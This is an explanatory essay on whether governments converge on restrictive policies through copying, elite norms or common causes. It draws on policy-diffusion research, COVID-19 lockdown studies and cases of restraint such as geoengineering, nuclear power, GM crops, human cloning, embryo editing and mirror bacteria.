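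Governments can all make the same mistake even if each acts sensibly. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) mentions economic models in which people learn from a few leaders' decisions and disregard their own information. Suppose each government's own evidence favours the better of two policies two-thirds of the time. Governments choose one after another and can see earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them. If a government's own evidence and what it infers from earlier choices are evenly balanced, it follows its own evidence.

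If the first two governments choose the same policy, the third should copy them even if its own evidence disagrees, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Its choice then reveals nothing about its own evidence, so all the later governments copy too. In this example, there is a 20% chance that they will all settle on the worse policy. If thirty governments had pooled their evidence and followed the majority, the chance would have been about 3%.

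Hanson's complaint is most convincing when a failed experiment hurts only the country that tries it. If one country's mistake could harm everyone, other countries may want a policy that no country departs from.

### Coordination without agreement

Grace describes similar conformity but views it much more favorably. She discusses shared interest, which stops people from eating sand, imitation, which influences how they dress, and stigma, which enforces norms such as those about what people may say in public. People punish those who break these norms and sometimes those who don't join in the punishment. Such a norm can survive even if very few people agree with the reasons for it.

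Grace thinks governments in different places might write similar laws because they have similar interests, or because they respond to each other's norms as individuals do. She takes the similar caution of quite different countries as evidence that ethics, social influence and political power are not "very siloed by country". She concludes that a contest between countries is not a very good model of the world.

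Her account is broader than Hanson's, since governments can recognise a shared interest without a world elite. Restraint may last longer in some of the cases it covers than in others. If a neighbour adopts a technology, a government that expects it to hurt its own country still has reason to avoid it, unlike one that was only copying its neighbours.

### Four ways a policy can spread

For decades, political scientists have studied how governments influence each other, mostly by looking at economic policy. Simmons and colleagues asked why so many countries adopted free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century, and distinguished four mechanisms of policy diffusion. In learning, a government adopts a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere. In emulation, it does so because other countries regard the policy as proper. In coercion, a stronger state or an international organisation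 pressures the government to adopt the policy. In competition, the government fears losing trade or investment to countries that have already adopted it.

Any of these could produce the same similarity between the countries' policies. The table uses the example of an imaginary American aircraft safety rule that another country later adopts, and adds the possibility that neither country influenced the other.

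| Explanation | Why the other country adopts the rule | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Its officials see that crashes fell after the United States adopted the rule | Countries copy rules that worked and ignore ones that failed |
| Emulation | Its officials think every respectable aviation authority has such a rule | Countries copy those they admire or resemble, whether or not the rule worked |
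| Coercion | The United States threatens to turn away its airlines | Countries that depend most on the United States comply soonest |
| Competition | Its manufacturers must meet the rule to sell planes in America, and want their rivals at home to meet it too | Countries follow the markets they sell to or the rivals they compete with |
| Independent choice | It has had similar crashes and reached the same conclusion | A country's own circumstances predict when it acts, and other countries' choices add nothing |

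Governments sometimes choose the same policy because they learn from one another, but they often learn badly. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of the research (Gilardi, 2012), describes how savings rose dramatically after Chile privatised pensions in 1981. Many Latin American governments adopted similar reforms before it became clear that the rise had mostly had other causes. Governments can also draw sensible conclusions from surprising cases. When Switzerland was considering smoking bans, a leading newspaper argued that they would be easy to introduce there because Italy, which was not known for enforcing rules, had done so without much trouble.

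Emulation is closest to what Hanson describes. Gilardi summarises an account by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink in which a few campaigners first persuade some governments to accept a new norm. Once about a third of the possible adopters have accepted it, the rest come under pressure to follow. Gilardi adds that supporters of a policy at first have to show that it is needed, but later its opponents have to justify doing without it.

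International election monitoring spread in this way. By 2006, foreign observers attended more than 80% of elections outside established democracies. Even leaders who intended to cheat invited them, because refusing would have looked like admitting it.

Evidence about coercion is mixed. Countries hoping to join the European Union changed many of their laws to qualify, and one study attributed about 40% of the variation in the quality of their regulation to the prospect of membership. But even weak Latin American governments that needed the World Bank's money rejected parts of its advice on pensions. The World Bank may look less influential than it is, because it concentrates on the governments most likely to resist.

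People who emphasize rivalry between states have competition in mind, which usually encourages countries to adopt whatever brings an advantage. For example, a country that exports coffee to Europe is more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors if other coffee exporters have signed them. But competition can also spread restrictions. When California tightened its limits on car emissions, manufacturers had to meet them to keep selling there. Having paid for cleaner cars, they had a reason to want the same limits elsewhere. A large market therefore has some power to spread its rules abroad if producers need its customers.

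Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons later concluded from a collection of studies that the evidence for competition and emulation was strong. They were more doubtful that governments learn in the way economics textbooks describe, because this requires more information and better reasoning than governments can usually manage.

### A world culture

World society theory takes emulation much further. In *World Society and the Nation-State*, the sociologists John Meyer, John Boli and colleagues (1997) argue that governments get their aims, and even their idea of what a state is, from models that circulate worldwide. International organisations, scientists and professional associations develop these models and teach them to governments.

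"World Society and the Nation-State" considers what would happen if explorers discovered an unknown society on an island. It predicts that, whatever its history, the society would soon have ministries, a census, a constitution, schools and a seat at the United Nations. Economists would have advice for it before visiting. Few people would propose colonising it, though many would have two centuries earlier. The islanders would choose all this for themselves, but from a small set of options developed elsewhere.

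Their evidence is that countries resemble each other more than their wealth or traditions would suggest. For instance, women's university enrolment rose rapidly over about the same period in rich and poor countries, and in Western and Islamic ones. Sometimes the copying was almost accidental. In the 1950s, statisticians at UNESCO, the UN's education agency, reported school enrolments as if every country had six years of primary school and two three-year stages of secondary school. Many countries later organised their schools this way, generally without checking whether it suited them.

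Meyer and colleagues also argue that shared culture is so influential partly because there is no world government. They compare world society to Alexis de Tocqueville's America of the 1830s, where voluntary associations did much of what a state might have done elsewhere. If they are right, the lack of a world government, which pessimists regard as the main obstacle to restraint, also makes shared opinion more influential.

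States often adopt a policy on paper and do little to carry it out. Creating an education ministry, for example, is easier than building schools. This gap is a weakness in the theory, but Meyer and colleagues make it one of the theory's predictions and call it decoupling. A ban on a technology may be easier to carry out than a school-building program, since the government only has to stop people from doing something. But a country that could never have used the technology gives up nothing by banning it, so a long list of bans can make it seem that countries have sacrificed more than they have.

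World society theory explains slow changes better than sudden ones. The models it describes took decades to develop, whereas the elites Hanson describes supposedly changed pandemic policy worldwide in a few weeks.

### Lockdowns in the spring of 2020

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examined how five measures spread among 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies: school closures, workplace closures, bans on public events, limits on movement within the country and public information campaigns. Within two weeks in March 2020, four of the five spread to about 80% of these countries, although the countries had very different hospitals, populations and numbers of infections.

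Sebhatu and colleagues recorded the day on which each country adopted each measure nationwide, between 15 January and 30 March. They then estimated the hazard, which is the rate at which countries that have not yet adopted a measure do so at a given moment. They counted time from a country's first reported case and used the formula

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate, and each x is a factor that might make a country adopt the measure sooner or later. These factors included the number of countries in the same region that had already adopted it, the country's democracy score, its death rate from the virus, its hospital beds and its population density. When x rises by 1, the hazard is multiplied by exp(β), the hazard ratio.

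Each additional adopter in the region raised the rate of adoption by 32% (hazard ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 13% to 54%). These effects multiply, so three more adopters would make the rate about 2.3 times as high. Densely populated countries also acted sooner, and each extra hospital bed per 1,000 people lowered the rate by 30%. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of adoption.

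More democratic countries were slower to adopt. Each extra point on a 100-point democracy scale lowered the rate of adoption by 6%, so ten points nearly halved it, although this result was only just statistically significant. But stronger democracies were also more sensitive to their neighbours. When Sebhatu and colleagues allowed for this, the hazard ratio for one more adopter became 0.471 × 1.013ᴰ, where D is the democracy score. That gives about 1.2 for a country one standard deviation below the average score and 1.5 for a country one standard deviation above it. They had not expected this result, but it would fit Hanson's premise about blame, since leaders who face voters and a free press have more to fear from unflattering comparisons.

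None of this proves that governments copied each other, because other reasons for alarm grew throughout March along with the number of earlier adopters. Hospitals in northern Italy filled up, the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and Imperial College London published an influential forecast on 16 March. Hanson says that authorities changed their minds without strong new evidence, which is hard to accept given these events.

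Sebhatu and colleagues got the same main results when they allowed for the pandemic declaration. The effect was weaker when they counted adopters across the whole OECD instead of in the same region, as one would expect if governments watch their neighbours. But viruses also spread between neighbours, and official counts missed many early infections, so nearby governments may have had similar reasons to act. Sebhatu and colleagues call a universal threat "at best, a partial answer" to why countries acted together, but copying may also be only part of the answer.

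In *The value conflict between freedom and security*, Saam, Friedrich and Engelhardt (2022) point out that national pandemic plans already included school closures, so a government that closed its schools might have been following its own plan. The plans did not include border closures, which are therefore better evidence of influence from abroad.

### Sweden and the later waves

In *Decision-Making in the Dark*, Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025) had more data because they followed OECD countries until March 2022. They found that a country tended to tighten its restrictions in the days after its neighbours did, but was no more likely to relax them after its neighbours had. If the countries had only been responding to the same outbreaks, we would expect them to relax restrictions at similar times too. But infections often rise faster than they fall, so shared outbreaks might explain some of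 the difference.

ECAEF's *Policy emulation and government intervention*, by one of these researchers, compares how much a government responded to its neighbours' policies and to deaths at home. A typical increase in the neighbours' strictness had about twice the effect of a typical increase in deaths. Governments also copied the nearest countries rather than those that had controlled the virus best, which suggests they were emulating more than learning.

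The account suggests that officials exaggerated the risks of reopening and disliked admitting they had been too strict. It concludes that governments probably kept restrictions for too long. ECAEF, a free-market foundation, welcomes that conclusion, but evidence that governments copied each other cannot show whether the restrictions did more good than harm.

Hanson's theory may need to be changed. He expects regulators to fear being different in either direction, but these governments seem to have been more afraid of being too lax than too strict.

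The two studies disagree about which countries copy others most. Curini and colleagues found that countries with weaker institutions were more influenced by their neighbours, while Sebhatu and colleagues found that stronger democracies were. Both could be right, because a country can have fair elections and a poorly run health service. Other research on democracies is also mixed, and Saam and colleagues list some studies in which democracies were slower to impose restrictions and others that found no link.

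Saam and colleagues studied 20 democracies and 20 autocracies from February to June 2020 and found no substantial difference between the two groups in the average strictness of their Covid-19 rules. This similarity is surprising because the two groups choose their leaders so differently. Strictness still varied between individual countries, and among the autocracies the rules were looser where more people valued freedom above security.

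Sweden was the most famous exception. In spring 2020 it kept restaurants and schools for younger children open and relied mostly on advice. Sebhatu and colleagues charted how quickly countries adopted four of the measures, and Sweden appears in only one of the charts. Denmark, Norway and Finland had all closed most of their schools in March, so a theory of copying would have predicted that Sweden would do the same.

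Swedish officials faced plenty of criticism at home and abroad, as Hanson would expect, but they did not give in to it. Their public health agency is unusually independent of ministers, which may have helped. Sweden later moved closer to its neighbours' policies, limiting public gatherings to eight people in November 2020.

Other countries' Covid policies diverged after the first wave. Switzerland opened its ski resorts in the winter of 2020–21, while Italy kept its closed. Denmark lifted nearly all its restrictions on 1 February 2022, and two months later China confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes. Hanson's claim that policy varies more over time than between countries fits March 2020 well but spring 2022 badly. Sebhatu and colleagues note that governments copy each other most when they are least sure what works. By 2022 governments had vaccines and two years of experience,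 and their circumstances and aims had grown more different.

### Telling copying from a common cause

*Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2016) compares convergence without copying to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain. The statistician Francis Galton raised the problem of telling such convergence apart from copying in 1889, after hearing a paper that compared marriage customs in different societies. He objected that some of the societies might have got their customs from the same source, so the paper might have counted one invention several times.

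Researchers usually begin by assuming that governments decide independently. They predict each country's policy from its own circumstances, such as its wealth and who governs it, and from events that affect everyone. Then they add a weighted average of other countries' policies:

wᵢ₁y₁ + wᵢ₂y₂ + wᵢ₃y₃ + …

Here yⱼ is country j's policy in the previous year, and wᵢⱼ measures how closely country j is connected to country i, the one under study. If this average still improves the prediction, the governments were probably not deciding independently.

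The weights determine which kind of influence the test can find. Weighting countries by shared borders tests whether neighbours matter, and weighting them by similar exports tests for competition. Beth Simmons and Zachary Elkins used this method to study how 182 countries opened or closed their economies to foreign money. According to Gilardi, they found that a country tended to follow those that competed with it for capital and those that shared its main religion. Religion is unlikely to affect whether a financial policy works, so the link with religion looks more like emulation.

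Adding a separate term for each year removes the effect of a shock that hits every country equally, but not the effect of one that hits only some countries, such as an outbreak in one region.

Detecting that governments influence each other is easier than identifying the mechanism. Maggetti and Gilardi examined 114 articles and found that researchers measured the same mechanism in different ways and also used the same measure for different mechanisms. The number of earlier adopters, for example, could reflect a growing norm or growing evidence that a policy works. Geographical closeness is consistent with every mechanism. Sebhatu and colleagues combined these two measures by counting earlier adopters in the same region. Their result may therefore show that governments influenced each other without showing which mechanism was responsible.

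Legal texts sometimes show that one government copied another's policy. Two governments facing a common threat might each choose the same sensible policy, but they are unlikely to make the same clerical error independently. When Venezuela wrote a blacklist of tax havens, it copied Mexico's law so closely that the text referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Venezuela even blacklisted itself, because Mexico's list had included it.

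### Powerful states, pioneers and the trouble with "elites"

Some leaders who appear to agree may be giving in to outside pressure. Simmons and colleagues say that to show this, researchers must identify who applied the pressure, establish that they wanted the policy, and show how they could influence the countries that adopted it. This is easier to show for nuclear power than for lockdowns. China and Italy were the first to impose large lockdowns, but neither could force other rich countries to follow, and the American president was impatient to reopen his own country by Easter.

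A powerful state can also influence others without threatening them, by paying for research or setting the terms of a debate. Simmons and colleagues admit that coercion is hard to distinguish from emulation in such cases. Hanson could accept much of this, since he says some members of the world elite have far more influence than others.

John Nye argues that latecomers hesitate to defy the standards of the first few countries to regulate a technology. This also fits Hanson's theory, but it explains why policies stay the same better than why they suddenly change. Latecomers also don't always defer. In 1989 New Zealand, a small country, broke with decades of common practice by creating tradable rights to radio frequencies. It turned out to be ahead of a trend, and the United States started auctioning licences five years later, although only money was at stake.

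A more basic objection is that "elites" could mean anyone whose opinion happened to win. One Overcoming Bias reader pointed out that people count as elite if governments accept their proposals and not if governments reject them, and called this "More definition than explanation". The same objection applies if elites are defined as the people whose shared opinion governments are reluctant to defy.

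To test whether elite opinion influences the policies governments choose, someone would have to name the elites in advance, perhaps members of certain scientific academies and editors of certain newspapers, and record their opinions before governments acted. Simmons and colleagues suggest a related test: whether countries with more ties to international professional groups are more likely to adopt those groups' favoured policies, after accounting for other influences. Hanson's claim that elites overrule the usual experts could also be tested in cases where the two groups had publicly disagreed.

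Such a test would need to include countries whose leaders care little about foreign approval. Another reader mentioned Iran, which lets people sell their kidneys although many doctors elsewhere disapprove, and China, which kept its one-child policy for more than three decades. These exceptions suggest that the world elite's influence depends on who belongs to that elite, and may be weakest in some of the states whose restraint would matter most.

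Even a clear link between elites and policy would not show which influenced the other. American-trained economists, many of whom had studied at the University of Chicago, played a large part in Latin America's free-market reforms. But Simmons and colleagues point out that governments may have sent students to Chicago because they already wanted such reforms.

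## Technologies held back in many countries without a treaty

A government that copies another's pension reform or school closures seldom gives a rival an advantage by doing so. Civilian technologies that promised large gains are a better test of whether states can hold back together. How much each case proves depends on who could have gained, how much of the gain they would have kept, who objected, how many countries held back and whether any went ahead.

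### Geoengineering, reactors and deliberate infection

Jeffrey Heninger investigated three such cases for AI Impacts, and Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from the research in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. The table gives the estimates from *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts' catalogue of cases.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
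|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics committees | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic |

These figures are very rough. Korzekwa's summary puts the cost of forgoing nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some places, and gives the number of lives lost by forgoing challenge trials only as "many thousands".

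Geoengineering here means spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Korzekwa estimates it would cost $1–10 billion a year. A country would profit from doing it alone if its own share of the benefit exceeded the whole cost. It would need 1% of the total benefit on the least favourable figures, and 0.01% on the most favourable. India, a hot country with more than a sixth of the world's people, would presumably get more than 1%. So the usual explanation for neglected public goods, that nobody wants to pay for what everyone enjoys, doesn't work here.

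Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed it. The particles would take effect within months or years, and warming is not yet very damaging, so a country can wait. A country that used them might also be blamed for a neighbour's drought. The lack of research is harder to explain. Climate scientists and campaign groups have opposed even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, though that is difficult to show without experiments. In 2021 a Harvard team wanted to fly a balloon over Sweden just to test its equipment. The Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, objected along with environmental groups, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight.

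A taboo that depends on one small profession can weaken quickly. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, published an article on cooling the planet with particles, and within two years the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold. In 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research that included small outdoor trials, and the startup Stardust raised $60 million.

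Korzekwa says that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, as still happens with solar and wind power. If that fraction was 20%, four doublings would bring the cost down to 41% of its starting level, while an industry that stopped after one would only reach 80%. Restricting the use of a technology can therefore slow its development, because engineers learn by building. But regulation probably does not explain the whole tenfold increase. French costs also began rising after 1970, though much more gradually, and American utilities faced high interest rates and slower growth in demand.

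In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics committees seldom approve them. Korzekwa counts at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018. Britain began the first COVID-19 challenge trial in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. The time an earlier trial would have saved is uncertain, because researchers first had to prepare a safe dose of the virus, and ordinary trials went unusually fast with so many people catching it. Pfizer's main trial started in late July 2020 and had its first results by early November.

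Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is who could have captured the value: "it's not clear whether the temptation was closer to $10B or $1T." Pfizer would have gained little from finishing a month earlier, since governments had already ordered its vaccine and would still have wanted it in December. Most of the benefit would have gone to patients. Likewise, a whole population benefits from the cleaner air that nuclear power brings, but the utility that builds the plant cannot charge for it.

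This doubt seems to apply more to companies than to governments. A government would have kept much of the benefit of an earlier vaccine, since it would have saved lives and reopened businesses at home, and some politicians would have been re-elected as a result, yet governments still held back. But no government gained an advantage over another by vaccinating early, so the case is better evidence about caution than about rivalry.

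### Neighbours that chose differently

France and Italy both had nuclear plants in the 1970s. After the oil crisis of 1973, the French state built reactors that came to supply about 70% of the country's electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last plants in 1990. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, about 94% of voters in a second referendum rejected a plan to bring nuclear power back. France kept its reactors after both accidents.

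These two neighbours made opposite choices about nuclear power, although they belong to the same alliance and single market and their officials read the same accident reports. This counts against Hanson's use of nuclear power as a leading example of policies that converge across the world. Korzekwa takes the contrast between the two countries as evidence that social norms are usually local. He suspects that scientists have more influence across borders than most groups do, which may be why geoengineering research met similar resistance in many countries and nuclear power did not.

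Italy's rejection of nuclear power was expensive but not dangerous. The country has paid high prices for electricity and imports a good deal of it, some from French reactors. In 2025 the Italian government approved a bill that would allow new reactors in Italy, so economic pressure may yet end the refusal after almost forty years. The refusal also reduced risk regardless of what France did, because two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one. Korzekwa warns that risk might not add up this way for AI, where a single powerful system could endanger everyone.

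Genetically modified (GM) crops divided the United States and Europe in a similar way. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and GM varieties now cover more than 90% of the country's maize, soybean and cotton fields. The European Union stopped approving new ones in 1998. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules. By then the EU had started approving imports again, but European farmers still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain. More than half of the EU's members opted out of growing this maize when a 2015 law allowed them to.

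Seed companies and farmers would have gained most from growing GM crops in Europe, but the companies could sell elsewhere, and subsidies and tariffs protected European farmers from more productive competitors. European livestock also eat large amounts of imported GM soybeans, so Europe largely avoided growing GM crops but still used them. Consumers and environmental groups led the opposition, while many European scientific bodies considered the approved crops as safe as ordinary ones. If a single world elite had decided the matter, Europe and North America would probably have ended up with similar rules.

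Europe's rules did influence some countries that sold food to it. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize during a food shortage. Its government cited health, but also worried that GM seed would spread to local fields and endanger exports to Europe. Two large markets were therefore pulling other countries in opposite directions, and Brazil and Argentina followed the American example. A forecaster who expected convergence would have needed to know which market each country cared about.

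### Human cloning

No country is known to have produced a cloned human being, although scientists have known how to clone mammals since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996. Dozens of countries prohibit human cloning. The United States has no federal law against it, but some American states do, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that anyone who tried would need its permission. In 2005 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain and China voted against the declaration because they wanted to allow research on cloned embryos, but both oppose cloning to produce children.

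A private group could have pursued human cloning without any government's support. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced in December 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never provided evidence. Chinese scientists cloned two macaque monkeys in 2018, so the biological obstacles may be smaller now than in 2002. Small businesses have used the same techniques to clone pets, horses and cattle.

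We can nevertheless learn little about restraint under pressure from human cloning, because hardly anyone stood to gain from it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a comparable failure rate in humans would mean many miscarriages and probably some severely ill children. Infertile couples usually have better options. Even a ruthless government that wanted copies of its best soldiers or physicists would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up, and they might not want the same careers.

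### Edited embryos after He Jiankui

Parents could use heritable genome editing to prevent a disease or, some hope, to improve a healthy child. A survey by Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited it in 2020 and none expressly permitted it. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022) reports that 29 countries have ratified the European convention against it. So at least 46 of the 75 had prohibited it without being bound by that treaty.

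A prohibition counted in such a survey could be fairly weak. Japan's guidelines forbade researchers to implant an edited embryo but set no penalty for doing so (Kyodo News, *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos*, 2025).

He Jiankui tested the norm in a country that many people expected to ignore it. When he announced the birth of gene-edited twins in November 2018, the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, carried an article celebrating it as a Chinese breakthrough. The article disappeared as criticism spread, and more than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a letter condemning the experiment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues and found that the three had forged ethics documents.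 By then a third gene-edited child had been born.

China had no criminal law specifically against creating edited babies, so the court convicted He Jiankui under a general one. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. He Jiankui has left prison and returned to gene-editing research, but Foong (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, reports that he has no support from the Chinese government. So the only person known to have broken the norm got no protection from the state that might have benefited. But the episode embarrassed China, and its government might have been more tolerant of a secret programme with a clear military use.

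In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples. The Russian health ministry called this premature and agreed with the World Health Organization's advice against it. Russia took the same position as the West despite their bad relations, though it had little to gain from going ahead.

Few couples would need embryo editing to avoid passing on a genetic disease, because most of those at risk can already test several embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would help those whose embryos would all have the disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports a 2019 estimate, based on 19 disorders, that fewer than a dozen American births a year would qualify. Up to 200 couples in India might qualify because of the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease.

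Some enthusiasts draw the opposite conclusion from these numbers. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". He said nearly everyone in the room wanted smarter babies or something similar. Many genes affect intelligence, each only slightly, so experts doubt that editing could raise it much. If it ever did, a government could worry about falling behind, and the norm would face a much harder test than it has so far.

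The norm has survived without obvious public enthusiasm. In a 2020 Pew survey, majorities in all 20 countries studied supported changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. In a 2026 poll in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy, more people supported than opposed editing embryos even to prevent asthma. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* objects that respondents were told nothing about the risks. The center campaigns against heritable editing, but its criticism is fair. Still, the surveys suggest that scientists and officials have done more than voters to keep the bans in place.

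Scientists have also used private contracts to restrict heritable gene editing in humans. The Broad Institute, which licenses several of the main gene-editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them for this purpose. Patents as well as governments may therefore limit what a company can do.

### The companies that want to go first

In the summer of 2025, an American startup called Manhattan Project became the first company to announce that it would pursue gene-edited babies, according to NPR (2025). Its co-founder Cathy Tie said she wanted to do it "in the light". The company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and Tie started Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that by September Origin was testing its repair method on cells in New York.

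The main American obstacle is a passage of about 100 words that Congress adds to its spending bill every year, which stops the FDA from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie hopes to get around this restriction with some states' "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments. Legislators wrote these laws for gravely ill patients, and a court might well refuse to apply them to an embryo.

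The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was considering working abroad, in the United Arab Emirates. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, Preventive denied trying to create a baby and said it was doing only preclinical research. Berry thought a well-funded team could implant an edited embryo abroad within 12 to 24 months. A month earlier, three scientific and industry societies had estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade, and had called for a ten-year moratorium.

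Hanson assumed that when one country forbids an industry, another will welcome it. Small jurisdictions seem most likely to welcome heritable editing, since they could earn money from visiting patients and have little scientific reputation to lose. South Africa might be among the first to allow it. Some legal scholars there argue that research-ethics guidelines issued in 2024 allow heritable editing, but the Center for Genetics and Society's *South Africa Does Not Allow Heritable Human Genome Editing* rejects that reading.

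At least one rich country, Japan, has tightened its rules. In July 2026 its parliament made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of 10 million yen, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Laboratory research remains legal, but scientists must submit their plans and wait 60 days before starting.

That research is weakening one of the arguments for the bans. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported changing two genes in human embryos by base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The method did not cause the widespread chromosome damage seen with earlier methods. But some edits were made in the wrong place, and some embryos became mosaics, whose cells did not all carry the same changes. A clinic can safely remove only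 a few cells for testing, so it could miss a fault in the rest. Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells embryo screening and eventually wants to offer editing, plans to pay for the next stage of the research.

*The Guardian* argued in an editorial that most bans on human embryo editing rest on safety concerns and would fall if editing became safe. The Center for Genetics and Society says that many rest on other objections, such as inequality and eugenics. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, wants a temporary moratorium while people debate embryo editing.

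Britain's experience with a related technique suggests that a country can leave the consensus without others following at once. In 2015 it legalized mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small part of an embryo's genetic material to prevent disease. British doctors announced the first eight births in July 2025. Girls born this way can pass the change to their own children. Australia has since legalized the technique, but the American spending rule still blocks it in the United States.

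### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists have recently tried to stop mirror bacteria before anyone could build them. Amino acids and sugars come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and every known organism uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

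In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause catastrophic harm, and recommended that nobody create them. Some of these scientists had been working towards creating them. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, most scientists who had considered the question had assumed that mirror life would barely interact with ordinary life, and many changed their minds after discussing it in more detail. Think Global Health has since reported that, as far as its contributors know, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria has stopped.

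Very little money was at stake. The field was small and its goal was at least a decade away. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the J. Craig Venter Institute, which does research in synthetic biology, finds no beneficial use for the bacteria. Mirror proteins might make good drugs because they last longer in the body, but chemists can make them without living cells. Giving up the chance of a famous result was a real sacrifice for the scientists who stopped, but such a result would not tempt many governments.

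There is less agreement about the research that leads up to mirror life than about creating it. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life, and a statement at a 2025 conference in Asilomar, California, opposed creating it unless research convincingly rules out severe risks. Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. In March 2026, a panel of scientists who advise the United Nations judged that mirror life was becoming easier to develop, according to BBC Science Focus. Laboratories have already made some of the parts, including mirror enzymes.

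Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks a mirror organism is far beyond present science. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in April 2026, reports that he and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature. Zhu gains from continuing such work, but he also has a point about its medical uses. The dispute is over how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror organism. An earlier stop gives up more useful research but leaves a defector more steps to take.

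### How long pauses last

Asilomar was also where scientists ended an earlier pause. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that a modified bacterium might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

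Other pauses have lasted much longer than their authors first proposed.

| What stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Most resumed in 1975 under safety rules |
| Approval of new GM crops in the EU | 1998 | Approvals resumed in 2004, but farmers still grow only one crop |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | March 2011 | A three-month shutdown led to a full phase-out, which ended in April 2023 |
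| Experiments to make bird flu spread between mammals | January 2012 | A planned 60-day pause lasted a year |
| New US funding for making flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | October 2014 | Funding resumed in December 2017 under new reviews |
| US reviews of pregnancies with edited embryos | December 2015 | Congress has renewed the ban every year |

The pause on recombinant DNA research was short partly because the people who imposed it wanted to do the experiments. They also had a specific fear, which they could reduce with better containment and weakened bacteria, and the first results were reassuring. Pauses on research into bird flu and other dangerous viruses shared some of these features, and ended when officials agreed on a procedure for approving the work.

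Unlike a safety concern, a moral objection has no clear point at which it is resolved. Better equipment can make cloning safer without settling whether it is acceptable. The organizers of the 2023 international summit on genome editing said that neither the evidence on safety nor the public debate was complete. Scientists can say what evidence would settle the safety question, but nobody has said how to tell when the public debate is complete.

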